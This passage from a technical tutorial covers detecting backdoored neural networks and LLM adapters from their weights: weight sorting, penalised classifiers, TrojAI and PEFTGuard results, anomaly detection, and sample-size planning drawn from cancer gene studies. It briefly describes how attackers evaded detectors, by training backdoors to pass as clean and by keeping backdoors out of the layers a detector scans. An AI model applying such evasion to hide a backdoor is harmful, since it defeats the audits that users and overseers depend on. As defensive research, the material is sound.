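3f(2x) + 5f(−x).

Swapping the two units only swaps the terms of this sum, so the network still computes the same function, but its incoming weights are now (−1, 2) instead of (2, −1). A layer of 12 units, the width that Clemens used, has 12!, or about 479 million, such orderings. Training from random starting weights produces an arbitrary one, so the thousandth weight in one model need not correspond to the thousandth in another model with the same architecture.

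Sorting the weights of each layer by size removes this noise. Both versions of the small network then give (−1, 2). The first feature is always the smallest weight in the layer and the middle one is the median, regardless of the order of the units. Norms and singular values also do not depend on this order. However, sorting discards the information about which units each weight connects.

Models fine-tuned from the same base mostly keep its ordering of neurons, so their weights already correspond. The auditor can subtract the base model's weights to isolate what fine-tuning changed. A LoRA adapter contains only this change, but stores it as two thin matrices that are multiplied together. Doubling one matrix and halving the other leaves the product unchanged, so features should come from the product rather than from each matrix separately.

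Huster and colleagues compared results with and without sorting on two sets of models. The models from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition, started from random weights, while those from the eleventh TrojAI round started from shared weights.

| Models | Starting weights | AUC unsorted | AUC sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Photos, 10 classes | random | 0.71 | 1.00 |
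| Photos, 100 classes | random | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Traffic signs | random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Round 11, MobileNet | shared | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Round 11, ResNet | shared | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Round 11, vision transformer | shared | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Sorting helped in three of the four cases with random starting weights. It hurt in all three cases with shared starting weights, where it discarded useful information about position. The classifier separated the 100-class models perfectly without any alignment, which is puzzling.

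### Ridge and lasso

When features outnumber models, many hyperplanes separate the training models perfectly, and ordinary logistic regression has no best answer. It can always reduce its training loss a little further by making the coefficients larger. A penalty on large coefficients solves this. With coefficients w₁ to w_p and a penalty strength λ, the two common versions minimise

ridge: training loss + (λ/2)(w₁² + … + w_p²)

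lasso: training loss + λ(|w₁| + … + |w_p|).

The difference between ridge and lasso is easiest to see with one coefficient. Suppose the training loss is (w − a)²/2, which is lowest at w = a without a penalty. For ridge, setting the derivative to zero gives w − a + λw = 0, or w = a/(1 + λ). For lasso and a positive a, the same step gives w = a − λ, unless a is smaller than λ, when the minimum is at w = 0. With λ = 0.5, a coefficient of 2 shrinks to 1.33 under ridge and to 1.5 under lasso, while a coefficient of 0.3 shrinks to 0.2 under ridge and becomes zero under lasso.

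Lasso selects features as it fits them, and generally keeps no more features than there are models in the training set. The result is easy to interpret but unstable. If two weights carry the same information, lasso penalizes coefficients of 1 and 0 the same as 0.5 and 0.5, so small changes in the training set can change which weight it keeps. Ridge tends to split the coefficient evenly, because its penalty for 0.5 and 0.5 (0.5² + 0.5²) is half its penalty for 1 and 0 (1² + 0²). Ridge is usually the safer choice when a flaw affects many related weights slightly, while lasso is better suited to a flaw that affects a few weights strongly.

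A penalty also helps explain why simple classifiers often match complex ones when models are scarce. Ridge coefficients are always a weighted sum of the training rows, so with 40 models and 1,000 features, fitting them means choosing 40 numbers and an intercept. A small neural network with 100 hidden units would have about 100,000 weights to fit from the same 40 models. It could represent more complicated differences between the classes, but 40 models are seldom enough to tell which of those differences are real.

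Naive Bayes is a very simple classifier that looks at each weight separately and adds up the evidence. After training on 1,600 of Clemens's networks, it beat a neural network on four of the five simple machines, by 99% to 85% in one case, and lost on the fifth by 61% to 66%. Its success is surprising given the reordering problem. It may have done well because the usual version of naive Bayes also uses the spread of each weight, and reordering doesn't remove a difference in spread between the classes.

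The result was different when Clemens asked which of 100 randomly generated machines a network imitated, with 1,000 networks for each machine. The neural network classifier was right 46% of the time and naive Bayes 23%. The task and the networks also differed, so the larger training set may not fully explain the change, but a flexible classifier needs roughly this kind of collection to show an advantage.

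### Linear weight classification

Huster and colleagues' 2024 detector combined most of these ideas. They asked whether a hyperplane could separate clean from backdoored models with every weight as a feature, and built a separate classifier for each architecture in four steps:

1. Subtract the reference model's weights if the models share one, then divide each tensor (a block of weights, such as one layer's matrix) by its standard deviation.
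2. Fit a logistic regression to each tensor alone, using part of the training models, and measure its AUC on the rest. Repeat this over several splits and keep the 25 tensors with the highest average.
3. Compute the AUC that each remaining weight achieves alone, and keep the 1,000 weights whose AUC is furthest from 0.5.
4. Fit a penalised logistic regression to these 1,000 weights. To set the penalty, hold out a random tenth of the training models 30 times for each candidate strength, pick the strength that does best on the held-out models, and refit on all of them.

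Step 1 subtracts the reference so that the division then rescales the changes instead of the full weights. The subtraction alone does not make the classes easier to separate, since it moves every model by the same amount. Step 2 keeps large tensors from crowding out small ones. A table of word embeddings may have 20 million weights and a normalisation layer only 64, yet the 64 may be more informative. In step 3, an AUC of 0.1 is as useful as 0.9, because it means the weight is usually lower in backdoored models.

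The held-out tenth in step 4 gives a fair estimate only if steps 2 and 3 did not use it. This matters less for the results below, because TrojAI's organisers scored the detectors on separate test models. They also reported cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes. Lower is better, and a detector that always outputs 50% scores 0.69.

| Round | Task | Training models | Architectures | AUC | Cross-entropy | Best other AUC |
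|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | 144 | 2 | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image recognition | 288 | 3 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.96 |
| 13 | Object detection | 121 | 3 | 0.52 | 1.14 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 238 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | 120 | 3 | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 222 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 1.00 |

The same method matched or beat every competitor in three of the six rounds, although the other teams had tailored their methods to each round. Reference subtraction raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.96 in round 10 and from 0.90 to 0.97 in round 15. It made no difference in rounds 14 and 16, where the models started from random weights and had no common reference. In round 16 the detector ranked models fairly well, but its probabilities were no more useful than predicting 50% for every model.

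In round 13, the test models and their triggers differed from those in the training set. Huster and colleagues tried seven versions of the method, and all scored between 0.51 and 0.56. A shortage of models cannot be the main reason for the low scores, since round 15 had about as many per architecture. The detector was often confidently wrong, as its cross-entropy of 1.14 shows. The only method to exceed 0.8 used trigger inversion, which searches for an input that sets off the backdoor, so it depends less on what earlier backdoored models looked like.

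The method can work even when the training and test networks have different triggers. Huster and colleagues also trained 400 small networks to recognise clothing, with either a checkerboard or a watermark as the trigger. Classifiers trained on one trigger and tested on the other reached AUCs of 0.83 to 1.00 with sorted weights, but only 0.45 to 0.63 with unsorted weights.

Round 9 tested small training sets, with about 23 models for each of nine classifiers. Some classifiers worked, but many did poorly. One reason may be that some weights separate the classes by chance. If 11 of the 23 models are backdoored and the labels are unrelated to the weights, there are C(23, 11) = 1,352,078 ways to assign the labels, and for any given weight two of them separate the classes perfectly. Among 50 million weights, about 74 would therefore have a perfect AUC by chance, and step 3 would rank them at the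 top. With 25 models of each class, the expected number of such weights is less than one millionth.

Adding the round's test models to the training set gave each classifier about 93 models to train on. Every classifier then reached an AUC of at least 0.6 on another set, with an average of 0.77. Based on how the AUC rose with training set size in the 2022 challenge, Huster and colleagues estimated that the method generally needs about 50 training models. The clothing networks needed only 20 to exceed an AUC of 0.95 with sorting, so the number required depends heavily on how strong a trace the backdoor leaves.

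### Detectors for adapters

Weight-based detection has since moved largely to adapters. In *PEFTGuard*, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) released 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters and trained neural networks to tell them apart. Their classifier takes in the full weight changes of two attention matrices in every layer. For Llama-2-7B, that is 64 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, or over a billion numbers per adapter. A convolutional layer condenses the matrices by passing a small filter over them before the final classification.

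This classifier is far more complex than logistic regression on 1,000 weights, yet it needed few examples, reaching 97% accuracy with 100 training adapters and 100% with 200. However, both classes came from the same production process, and the traces seem to have been strong. The classifier's design still mattered, since replacing the convolutional layer with simple averaging cut accuracy from 98% to 50% on another set of adapters.

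Sun and colleagues also trained the classifier on one of four kinds of backdoor and tested it on another. The triggers were a rare word, a fixed sentence, a particular sentence structure and a biblical style. In 11 of the 12 combinations, accuracy was between 50% and 64%. The AUCs were higher, from 0.66 to 0.99, so the classifier often ranked the unfamiliar adapters fairly well but its threshold was wrong. Training on three kinds at once, with some changes to the method, gave 90% to 95% accuracy on the fourth.

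A classifier trained on ordinary LoRA adapters failed in a stranger way on AdaLoRA, a variant that adjusts the adapter's rank during training. Its AUC was 0.000, meaning that every backdoored AdaLoRA adapter scored lower than every clean one. The difference it had learned separates the classes in both variants but in opposite directions, so it is unlikely to be a general sign of a backdoor.

The 2026 detector by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues again used logistic regression, with 20 summary statistics, and classified all of its test adapters correctly. The two results don't show which approach is better, because the teams used different collections of models and accuracy was close to its ceiling on both tasks. When only a few models are available, the 20 statistics are the more cautious starting point.

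### Training many cheap models

One way around the shortage is to train many models just for the classifier. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, trained 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored networks for each task. To reduce training time, they used only 2% of the original training data. A network for handwritten digits took about 12 seconds to train, and the whole set took about 14 hours on one graphics card. Networks trained this way were often much worse at their task than the models under inspection. On small photos, the clean ones reached 39% accuracy, compared with 61% for the models under inspection.

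To cover many possible attacks, the team drew each backdoor at random, varying the trigger's shape, position, pattern and transparency, the wrong answer it produces and the share of poisoned training data. The features were each network's outputs on ten inputs. The team started with random noise for these inputs and adjusted them together with the classifier to make the outputs separate the two classes as well as possible. Tuning the inputs adds many more parameters to fit, which would risk overfitting with 40 models but is reasonable with 4,096.

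Across nine combinations of task and attack, the AUC ranged from 0.89 to nearly 1.00. It stayed above 0.89 for trigger shapes outside the random distribution, and above 0.92 for two attacks that do not poison the training data. When Xu and colleagues left one of six image architectures out of training and tested on it, the AUC fell to between 0.81 and 0.90, but they used only 64 training models per architecture in that experiment.

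The approach assumes that models trained with little compute carry the same traces as real ones, and that the random backdoors resemble the attacker's. Later tests suggest these assumptions are fragile. Sun and colleagues applied the method to adapters and found 88% accuracy on sentiment classification but 51% on instruction following, where the model writes free text. *ArcGen* (2025) reports that outputs from different architectures fall in different regions of the feature space, which severely weakens such detectors on architectures absent from their training data. The paper proposes training the feature extractor to produce similar features for models with the same kind of backdoor, whatever their architecture.

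Xu and colleagues found that an attacker who knows the classifier could always train a backdoored network to pass as clean. When they gave the classifier new random parameters, which the attacker could not know, and retuned only the inputs, the AUC rose back to between 0.76 and 0.97.

### Modelling clean models only

An auditor can also fit a detector to clean models alone and flag any model that differs from them. Unnervik and Marcel (2022) did this with face recognition networks in *An anomaly detection approach for backdoored neural networks*. They fine-tuned 30 clean networks and 22 in which a trigger makes one person pass as another. They fitted the detector to 18 of the clean networks and tested it on the other 12 and all 22 backdoored ones, getting an AUC of 1.0.

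One method gets many examples from few networks by cutting a layer's weight matrix into 1,792 vectors instead of treating it as one long row, so 18 networks supplied 32,256 vectors. The method compresses each vector from 512 numbers to 76 and fits a mixture of bell-shaped distributions to the result. A new network's score is the combined probability of its vectors, and a low score suggests tampering. But the vectors from one network are not independent, so the detector still has only 18 examples of how an entire clean network can vary.

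The conditions also favoured detection. All the networks started from the same weights and used the same face collection. The team fine-tuned only the last layers and looked for the backdoor there. It also gave extra weight in training to the two people involved in each backdoor, which may have left a separate trace in the networks.

Clean-only detection assumes that clean models closely resemble one another and that a flaw moves a model noticeably away from them. Adding features makes the second condition harder to meet. Suppose a backdoor shifts one feature by five standard deviations, and the detector adds up the squared deviations of all p features. If the features are independent and normally distributed, this total has a standard deviation of √(2p) among clean models, and the backdoor raises it by 25 on average. With 20 features, that increase is about four standard deviations and easy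 to detect, but with 10,000 features it is less than a fifth of a standard deviation. A classifier trained on both classes could learn to concentrate on the shifted feature, but a clean-only detector has no flawed examples from which to identify it.

Xu and colleagues compared the two approaches by training a second version of their classifier on clean networks only. For electricity meter readings, this version came close to the one trained on both classes, with AUCs of 0.94 and above. For handwritten digits, it reached an AUC of 0.62 with one kind of attack and did no better than guessing with another, while the version trained on both classes scored above 0.99 in both cases. The clean-only version also failed on film reviews. The team did not establish why.

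Variation among clean adapters is a further difficulty outside the laboratory. Adapters on a public website come from many makers, who use different datasets and settings, so a detector fitted to one maker's clean adapters could flag most of the clean adapters from other makers. Collecting clean models from many sources would help, but it also widens the range that counts as normal, which lets more backdoored models through.

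*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (November 2026) describes a method that needs no collection of clean or backdoored models. It uses a statistic computed from one fine-tuned language model's weights to rank every token in the vocabulary (the words and word fragments the model works with) as a possible part of the trigger. The top-ranked token belonged to the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models. The method trains no classifier, so it has no training set to overfit, and the auditor can test the suggested token by running the model. But the statistic assumes that the backdoor lies in the layers it scans. When attackers left those layers out of the backdoor training and filled them with other weight changes, the method succeeded in 0 of 16 cases.

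## How many models to train on

After choosing the features and the type of classifier, an auditor has to decide how many models to train the classifier on. Medical researchers took up the same question in the 2000s, after several teams published lists of genes that predicted the course of a cancer and the lists turned out to share almost no genes.

### Gene lists that disagreed

Two early breast cancer studies listed 456 and 231 genes, with only 17 in common. In *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer*, Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues looked for the cause within a single dataset of 96 patients, which ruled out differences between laboratories. The team that collected the data had ranked genes by their correlation with survival and built a classifier from the top 70. Ein-Dor and colleagues repeated the ranking on random groups of 77 patients, drawn with replacement to imitate recruiting new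 patients each time. On average, two of the resulting top-70 lists shared 12 genes.

With 77 patients, noise typically shifts a measured correlation by about 0.1 from its true value. The best genes had correlations of only 0.3 to 0.5, with hundreds of others close behind, so shifts of this size were enough to change the ranking. Seven other sets of 70 genes predicted survival about as well as the top 70, including the genes ranked 701 to 770. However, this comparison used only 19 test patients, too few to reveal small differences.

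Ein-Dor, Zuk and Domany (2006), in *Thousands of samples are needed to generate a robust gene list*, then calculated how many patients each study would need for the lists to agree. In their model, each gene's measured correlation is its true correlation plus random noise. After a standard transformation of the correlations, the noise in a study of n patients has a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 3), which is 0.12 for 77 patients and 0.02 for 3,000. They used this and the spread of the true correlations to estimate what fraction of genes two lists would share. For breast cancer, each study would need several thousand patients for the lists to overlap by 50%.

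*Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy* (Kim, 2009) checked this on real data by pooling eight breast cancer studies with 1,372 usable patients. Lists of 100 genes from random groups of 100 patients overlapped by 1.3% on average, and lists from groups of 600 overlapped by 16.6%. The model had predicted 20% for groups of 500 to 800. However, two random groups of 600 from this pool share about 262 patients, so lists from separate groups would overlap less.

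Jacobovic (2017), in *Are Thousands of Samples Really Needed to Generate Robust Gene-List*, argued that the model can overestimate how many patients are needed. The model's assumptions conflict with the common assumptions that only a few genes matter and that the measurements follow a normal distribution. In a simulation that badly violated the model's assumptions, the model overestimated the number required, and the recommended check did not detect the violation. Kim's results suggest that the estimate for breast cancer was at least roughly right.

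The predictions were in doubt as well as the gene lists. Most studies had chosen their genes on one training set and measured the error on one validation set, so a lucky split could make a poor set of genes look good. Michiels, Koscielny and Hill (2005), in *Prediction of cancer outcome with microarrays*, repeatedly split the patients in each of the seven largest studies at random, choosing the genes again for every training set. The chosen genes depended heavily on which patients were in the training set. Five of the seven studies did not classify patients better than chance, and the published results were more optimistic than the reanalysis. In six of the seven, the share of misclassified patients fell as the training set grew.

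### Stable lists and accurate predictions

A classifier can predict well even if the features it selects change with the training set. Suppose 1,000 weights are equally informative about a backdoor, and two auditors use separate sets of models to pick 20 of them each. Their lists will share 0.4 weights on average, but their classifiers will be about equally accurate.

Kim found this pattern in the breast cancer data, where classifiers trained on different random groups of 300 patients gave the same prediction for 94.6% of test patients, although their gene lists would have had little in common. For the leukaemia data, *Outcome prediction based on microarray analysis* compared nine ways of selecting genes. Five of them produced lists of 2, 4, 12, 17 and 70 genes, each of which classified 94% of the 34 test patients correctly. The study chose each list's length based on its score on those same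 patients, so the 94% is probably too high.

Classifiers that agree with one another can still be inaccurate. In Kim's study, the lowest average error was 34.7%, with 500 training patients, compared with 50% for guessing. The classifiers agreed partly because they made the same mistakes.

An auditor can screen adapters with an unstable list of features, but needs a stable list to say which layer or latents carry the backdoor, and that may require training on many times as many models.

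### Ten events per variable

For years, medical statisticians followed a rule of thumb of collecting at least ten events for every variable. An event is a case of the outcome being predicted, such as a death. Statisticians counted events instead of patients to account for rare outcomes. An auditor applying the rule to AI models would count whichever class has fewer models, so 20 features would require 200 backdoored models and at least as many clean ones.

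Shamsutdinova, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, trace the rule to a 1996 study by Peduzzi and colleagues. Some later researchers found five events per variable sufficient when the predictors were weakly correlated and the coefficients were penalized, while others wanted 20 to estimate the AUC accurately. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Separation-like irregularity and sample size optimism in high-discrimination logistic prediction models*, point to a flaw in the ratio, because adding patients without the outcome can reduce bias without changing the number of events per variable.

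The rule also doesn't account for how strongly the variables predict the outcome. It gives the same number of models whether 20 features separate the classes clearly or barely.

### Riley's criteria

Riley, Snell and colleagues (2018), in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB) 2018*, a collection of conference abstracts, proposed calculating the sample size from the amount of overfitting a researcher is willing to accept. The full method, published in 2019, sets three conditions for logistic regression:

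- The fitted coefficients should be at most about 10% too large.
- The fit to the training data should be only slightly better than the fit to new data, usually by no more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.
- The data should show the overall share of positive cases precisely, usually to within five percentage points.

The last condition matters little to auditors because they choose how many models to backdoor. The limit on the coefficients usually requires the most data.

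The weighted sum in a logistic regression is the log-odds. An overfitted classifier produces log-odds that are too far from zero, and multiplying them by the shrinkage factor S corrects them for new cases. For example, log-odds of 2 correspond to a probability of 88%. If S is 0.9, the log-odds should have been 1.8, a probability of 86%. If S is 0.5, they should have been 1, a probability of 73%.

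To estimate S in advance, let L measure how much better the classifier fits the training data than one that gives every model the same probability. (L is twice the difference in log-likelihood.) A feature unrelated to the label still raises L by about 1 on average, because it fits some of the noise. With p features, about p of the total is therefore luck, which gives

S = (L − p)/L = 1 − p/L.

If 20 features produce an L of 200, S is 0.9. Before training any models the auditor doesn't know L, but can express it through R², a measure of how well the features predict the label. In the version used here, named after Cox and Snell, R² on the training data equals 1 − e^(−L/n). Overfitting inflates it, so the R² to expect on new data is about S times as large. The training value is then R²/S, and L = −n ln(1 − R²/S). Putting this into the formula for S and solving for n gives

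n = p / ((S − 1) ln(1 − R²/S)).

For S = 0.9 and R² = 0.3, the logarithm is ln(2/3) = −0.405 and the denominator is 0.0405. Training on 20 features therefore requires 20/0.0405, or about 494 models, and training on 1,000 features requires about 24,700.

The auditor has to guess R² from a pilot or from earlier studies. If those give only an AUC, it is possible to convert it, and *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models* (2025) cites a method for doing so. The AUCs in this table assume that half the models are backdoored and that the log-odds follow a normal distribution with the same spread in each class:

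| R² | Corresponding AUC | Models for 20 features | Models for 1,000 features | Backdoored models per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.68 | 1,699 | 84,900 | 42 |
| 0.2 | 0.76 | 796 | 39,800 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 0.82 | 494 | 24,700 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 247 | 12,300 | 6 |

The last column shows why no single number of events per variable could work. At an R² of 0.5, the limit on the difference between training fit and new-data fit becomes the stricter condition and raises the number of models needed for 20 features from 247 to 372.

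Software sometimes takes the Nagelkerke R² as input instead, which is the Cox–Snell R² divided by its maximum. That maximum is 0.75 when the classes are the same size and lower when they are not. *A study protocol for a predictive model to assess population‑based risk*, which describes a planned tool for predicting pregnancy complications, assumed a Nagelkerke R² of 0.20 and an outcome that affects 7.6% of pregnancies. This corresponds to a Cox–Snell R² of about 0.083. With 118 coefficients, the formula then requires 12,196 people, or 7.9 events per coefficient. Entering 0.20 as the Cox–Snell R² would have given only about 4,700 people.

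p must include every feature the auditor considered, because any of them could have fit the noise. An auditor who measures 1,000 features and keeps the best 20 has p = 1,000, and needs 24,700 models instead of 494. A feature that enters the regression both as itself and squared counts twice. Features that the auditor discards without looking at the labels, such as near-duplicates of others, do not count. n is the number of independent models, so a group of closely related fine-tunes adds less to n than the number of models in the group.

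Researchers have since found that the formula is too lenient when the classes are easy to separate. Liang and colleagues simulated logistic regression without a penalty, using ten features and true AUCs from 0.70 to 0.90. They looked for the smallest training set at which S averaged at least 0.9 and fell below 0.8 in no more than 20% of repetitions. The formula came close to this size for moderate AUCs but recommended far too small a training set at 0.90. At that AUC, the classifier could often separate the classes almost perfectly in a training set of the recommended size, which drives the coefficients to extreme values. Audit classifiers are usually meant to reach an AUC above 0.9, so for them the formula gives a lower limit at best.

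Liang and colleagues' second requirement guards against an unlucky training set. If classifiers trained on n models reach the target only on average, many training sets of that size will produce a classifier that misses it. Shamsutdinova and colleagues recommend choosing n so that the classifier reaches the target with high probability, for example in 80% of training sets, and have released a program called *pmsims* that estimates this n by simulation. Riley and colleagues have also moved to simulation, in a more general framework that covers penalised regression and machine learning. *Minimum sample size for developing a multivariable prediction model using multinomial logistic regression* (Pate, Riley and colleagues, 2023) extends the original criteria to more than two classes, which would suit an auditor who wants to sort models into several kinds of flaw.

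### Dobbin and Simon's method

Riley's formula gives absurd answers for raw weights, requiring over a billion models for 50 million weights and an R² of 0.3. *Sample size planning for developing classifiers using high dimensional DNA microarray data* (Dobbin and Simon, 2006) presents a method designed for tables in which most features are irrelevant. The method calculates how many examples a classifier needs to come close to the best accuracy its features allow.

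The user supplies the number of features p, a tolerance such as five percentage points, and an effect size d, which is the difference between a feature's averages in the two classes divided by its standard deviation within a class. Dobbin and Simon assume a deliberately crude classifier, which tests every feature for a difference between the classes and adds up those that pass. Suppose the features are independent and normally distributed, and m of them are informative, all with effect size d. With classes of equal size, the best possible accuracy is Φ(d√m/2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x.

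A classifier trained on n models falls short of this because it misses some informative features and admits some useless ones. Let w be the chance that an informative feature passes the test, and α the chance that a useless one does. The expected accuracy is then approximately

Φ( (d/2) × mw / √(mw + (p − m)α) ).

The numerator counts the informative features that pass, and the square root grows with every feature that passes, informative or not. For each n, the method searches for the α that gives the highest accuracy. It starts with a small n and adds two models at a time until the accuracy is within the tolerance. Since the user rarely knows m, the method assumes the worst case, usually a single informative feature.

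If only one of 10,000 features is informative, with an effect size of 1.5, the best possible accuracy is Φ(0.75), or 77%. With 60 models and a selection threshold of α = 0.001, the informative feature passes 99% of the time, but about ten useless ones pass with it and accuracy is only 59%. With α = 0.00001, the informative feature passes 83% of the time and useless ones hardly ever do, so accuracy rises to 74%. This is within five points of the best possible, and Dobbin and Simon also recommend about 60 samples for this effect size. More models would not help much, because no classifier using these features could exceed 77%.

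For the same 10,000 features, Riley's formula would require about 247,000 models at an R² of 0.3. Riley assumes that the classifier estimates a coefficient for every feature, so the number of models needed grows in proportion to the number of features. Dobbin and Simon assume that a strict test removes nearly all the features, and making the test stricter requires few extra models. For a million features, their formula gives 74% accuracy with about 80 models, but they intended the method for 1,000 to 22,000 features.

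The small numbers depend on at least one feature having a large effect. Dobbin and Simon also calculated what happens when many features each have a small one:

| Informative features | Effect size | Best possible accuracy | Accuracy with 500 samples | Accuracy with 200 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.2 | 92% | 70% | 59% |
| 40 | 0.4 | 89% | 88% | 75% |
| 40 | 0.6 | 97% | 97% | 95% |

In the top row, a good classifier exists, but 500 samples are too few to find it. A ridge classifier might do better because it keeps every feature.

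The largest effect size in a pilot can be due to chance. With ten clean and ten backdoored models, the difference between the two class averages on a feature has a standard error of 0.45 standard deviations. Among 10,000 useless features, the largest observed difference will typically be about 1.8 standard deviations. An auditor who used this figure to calculate the sample size would conclude that fewer than 60 models are enough, even though none of the features carries any signal. Dobbin and Simon reduce this problem by pulling the estimated effects towards their average before taking the largest.

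If the classes differ in size, they suggest dividing the required number of models by twice the share of the smaller class. If 20% of the models are backdoored, 60 becomes 60/0.4 = 150, which includes 30 backdoored models, as many as in a balanced set of 60. An auditor who trains all the models can backdoor half of them and avoid needing the extra models.

The method controls only the average accuracy over many possible training sets. In one simulation with 24 samples, classifiers averaged 92% accuracy, but the worst reached 79%.

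### Learning curves

An auditor who already has some models can measure how accuracy improves with more of them. This means training the classifier on random subsets of different sizes, repeating all feature selection within each subset, and testing on models outside it. The average error at each size gives a learning curve. Researchers often describe it by an inverse power law,

error = a + b/nᶜ,

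where a is the error that would remain with unlimited data, and b and c describe how fast the rest disappears. Huster and colleagues used such a trend for their estimate of about 50 models.

Suppose the error is 30% with 25 models, 22.5% with 64 and 20% with 100. A curve with a = 0.10, b = 1 and c = 0.5 passes through all three points. It predicts that the error will be 15% with 400 models and will stay above 10% however many models are used.

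A different curve fits almost as well. With a = 0.15, c = 0.79, and b chosen to match the first and last points, the predicted error at 64 models is 22.1% instead of 22.5%, a difference too small to detect in a pilot of this size. But this curve predicts an error of 16.7% with 400 models and never falls to 15%. Shamsutdinova and colleagues report that such extrapolation has varied in accuracy, and that adding similar data from other sources to the pilot has made it more accurate.

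*pmsims* avoids extrapolating from a few points by simulating datasets of any size, but the simulated data must resemble the real data. Auditors can instead train more models. They might train 100, predict the error at 200, then train the second hundred and check the prediction. Fixing the stopping rule beforehand is best, since stopping as soon as the score looks good favours lucky results.

### When fewer models are enough

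Penalised classifiers have worked with far fewer models than Riley's formula requires. Huster and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.99 on the eleventh TrojAI round with 1,000 weights per classifier and about 96 training models for each architecture. The formula would require thousands of models even if only those 1,000 weights counted as predictors.

One reason is that the formula describes logistic regression with little or no penalty, whose coefficients can freely fit noise. A strong ridge penalty shrinks the coefficients, so 1,000 features can cause less overfitting than 20 unpenalized ones. The other reason is that the formula is meant to keep the classifier's probabilities accurate, whereas the AUC depends only on their order. Halving all the log-odds changes the probabilities but leaves the ranking of the models, and therefore the AUC, unchanged. Huster and colleagues' detector in the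 sixteenth TrojAI round, for example, had a fair ranking but useless probabilities. Overfitting can also disturb the ranking by making some coefficients too large and others too small, but the formula does not measure this.

Whether the probabilities need to be accurate depends on how they are used. An auditor who sends the ten highest-scoring adapters to a colleague for inspection needs only a good ranking, but blocking every adapter on a website with a backdoor probability above 95% requires that probability to be accurate.

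A penalty does not guarantee good probabilities, because the auditor must estimate its strength from the same few models. With 40 models, two random cross-validation splits can give very different penalties. *Incorporating Missing Data Considerations into Sample Size Calculations* (2026) cites a study by Riley and colleagues that, according to its title, found that penalisation and shrinkage produced unreliable clinical prediction models, especially with small samples. *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models* cites a review in which 67% of studies had a high risk of bias because their samples were too small.

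Small training sets work best when a flaw affects many features strongly. A single feature with an effect size of 1 allows at most 69% accuracy. If the features are independent, ten of them allow 94% and 40 allow 99.9%. The classifier doesn't have to find all of them. Strongly correlated features help much less, because they mostly repeat the same information.

Tests on real patient data by Dobbin and Simon show how much accuracy depends on the strength of the signal. A support vector machine (another classifier that draws a flat boundary) distinguished the two types of leukaemia with 87% accuracy after training on ten patients and 96% after training on 40. Dobbin and Simon's method had predicted 51% and 75%, because it assumed that only one gene was informative, when many probably were. When predicting whether lymphoma patients would survive two years, the same kind of classifier reached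 only 55% accuracy with 100 training patients.

A strong signal may not be the one the researcher is looking for. *Lack of sufficiently strong informative features limits the potential of gene expression* notes that many early breast cancer signatures predicted outcomes mainly because they reflected the tumour's grade and whether it had oestrogen receptors. Both affect the activity of many genes, and doctors can determine them without a gene chip. Good predictors have been hard to build for more uniform groups of patients. With 200 training samples, Kim found an error of 35.9% among patients with oestrogen receptors, slightly lower than the 38.7% among all patients, but both figures are high. An auditor whose classifier succeeds with 20 models may likewise have found a confound, and training another 200 models in the same way would only make the confound easier to detect.

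## Keeping test models out of feature selection and tuning

A test score predicts how a classifier will do on new models only if the test models played no part in building it. Most researchers know not to fit a classifier to its test examples, but they can more easily overlook the steps around the fitting, such as picking 20 weights out of a million or trying several penalties and keeping the best. When test models influence these choices, the score rises even if there is nothing to detect, an effect called selection bias.

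### The best of 10,000 useless features

Suppose an auditor has 20 clean and 20 flawed models and measures 10,000 features on each, none of which has anything to do with the flaw. Each feature still has some AUC on these 40 models, and chance moves it away from 0.5. With n₁ flawed and n₂ clean models, the standard deviation of this AUC is

√( (n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12n₁n₂) ).

The formula comes from ranking all N = n₁ + n₂ models by the feature. The AUC is the sum of the flawed models' ranks, minus a constant, divided by n₁n₂. If the feature is useless, those ranks are n₁ numbers drawn at random from 1 to N without replacement. Each has variance (N² − 1)/12, and their sum has variance n₁n₂(N + 1)/12. Dividing by (n₁n₂)² gives the variance of the AUC, (N + 1)/(12n₁n₂), and the formula is its square root.

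For 20 and 20 models, the standard deviation is √(41/4,800), or 0.092. The most extreme of 10,000 draws from a bell curve usually lies about four standard deviations from the centre, so the best feature should have an AUC of about 0.87 (or 0.13). The bell curve slightly exaggerates the extremes here, and the exact distribution of the ranks gives 0.85. The same calculation for other numbers of features and models, always with half of the models flawed, gives these typical values for the best useless feature:

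| Features | 20 models | 40 models | 200 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 10,000 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Now the auditor picks the ten best features using all 40 models, and then cross-validates a simple classifier that adds them up. On each of these features, the averages of the two classes differ by about 1.1 standard deviations. These differences arose by chance, but they extend to the held-out models because those models helped determine which features were selected. The formula from Dobbin and Simon's method gives an accuracy of Φ(1.1 × √10/2), or 96%, for ten independent features with an effect size of 1.1. Cross-validation will therefore show roughly 96% accuracy for a classifier that does no better than chance on new models.

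If the auditor instead reselects the ten features in each round of tenfold cross-validation, using only the 36 training models, the features will separate those 36 just as well. On the four held-out models, accuracy will average 50%, no better than chance. Accuracy in a single run can still be well above or below 50%, so auditors also need a permutation test.

### Demonstrations on gene data

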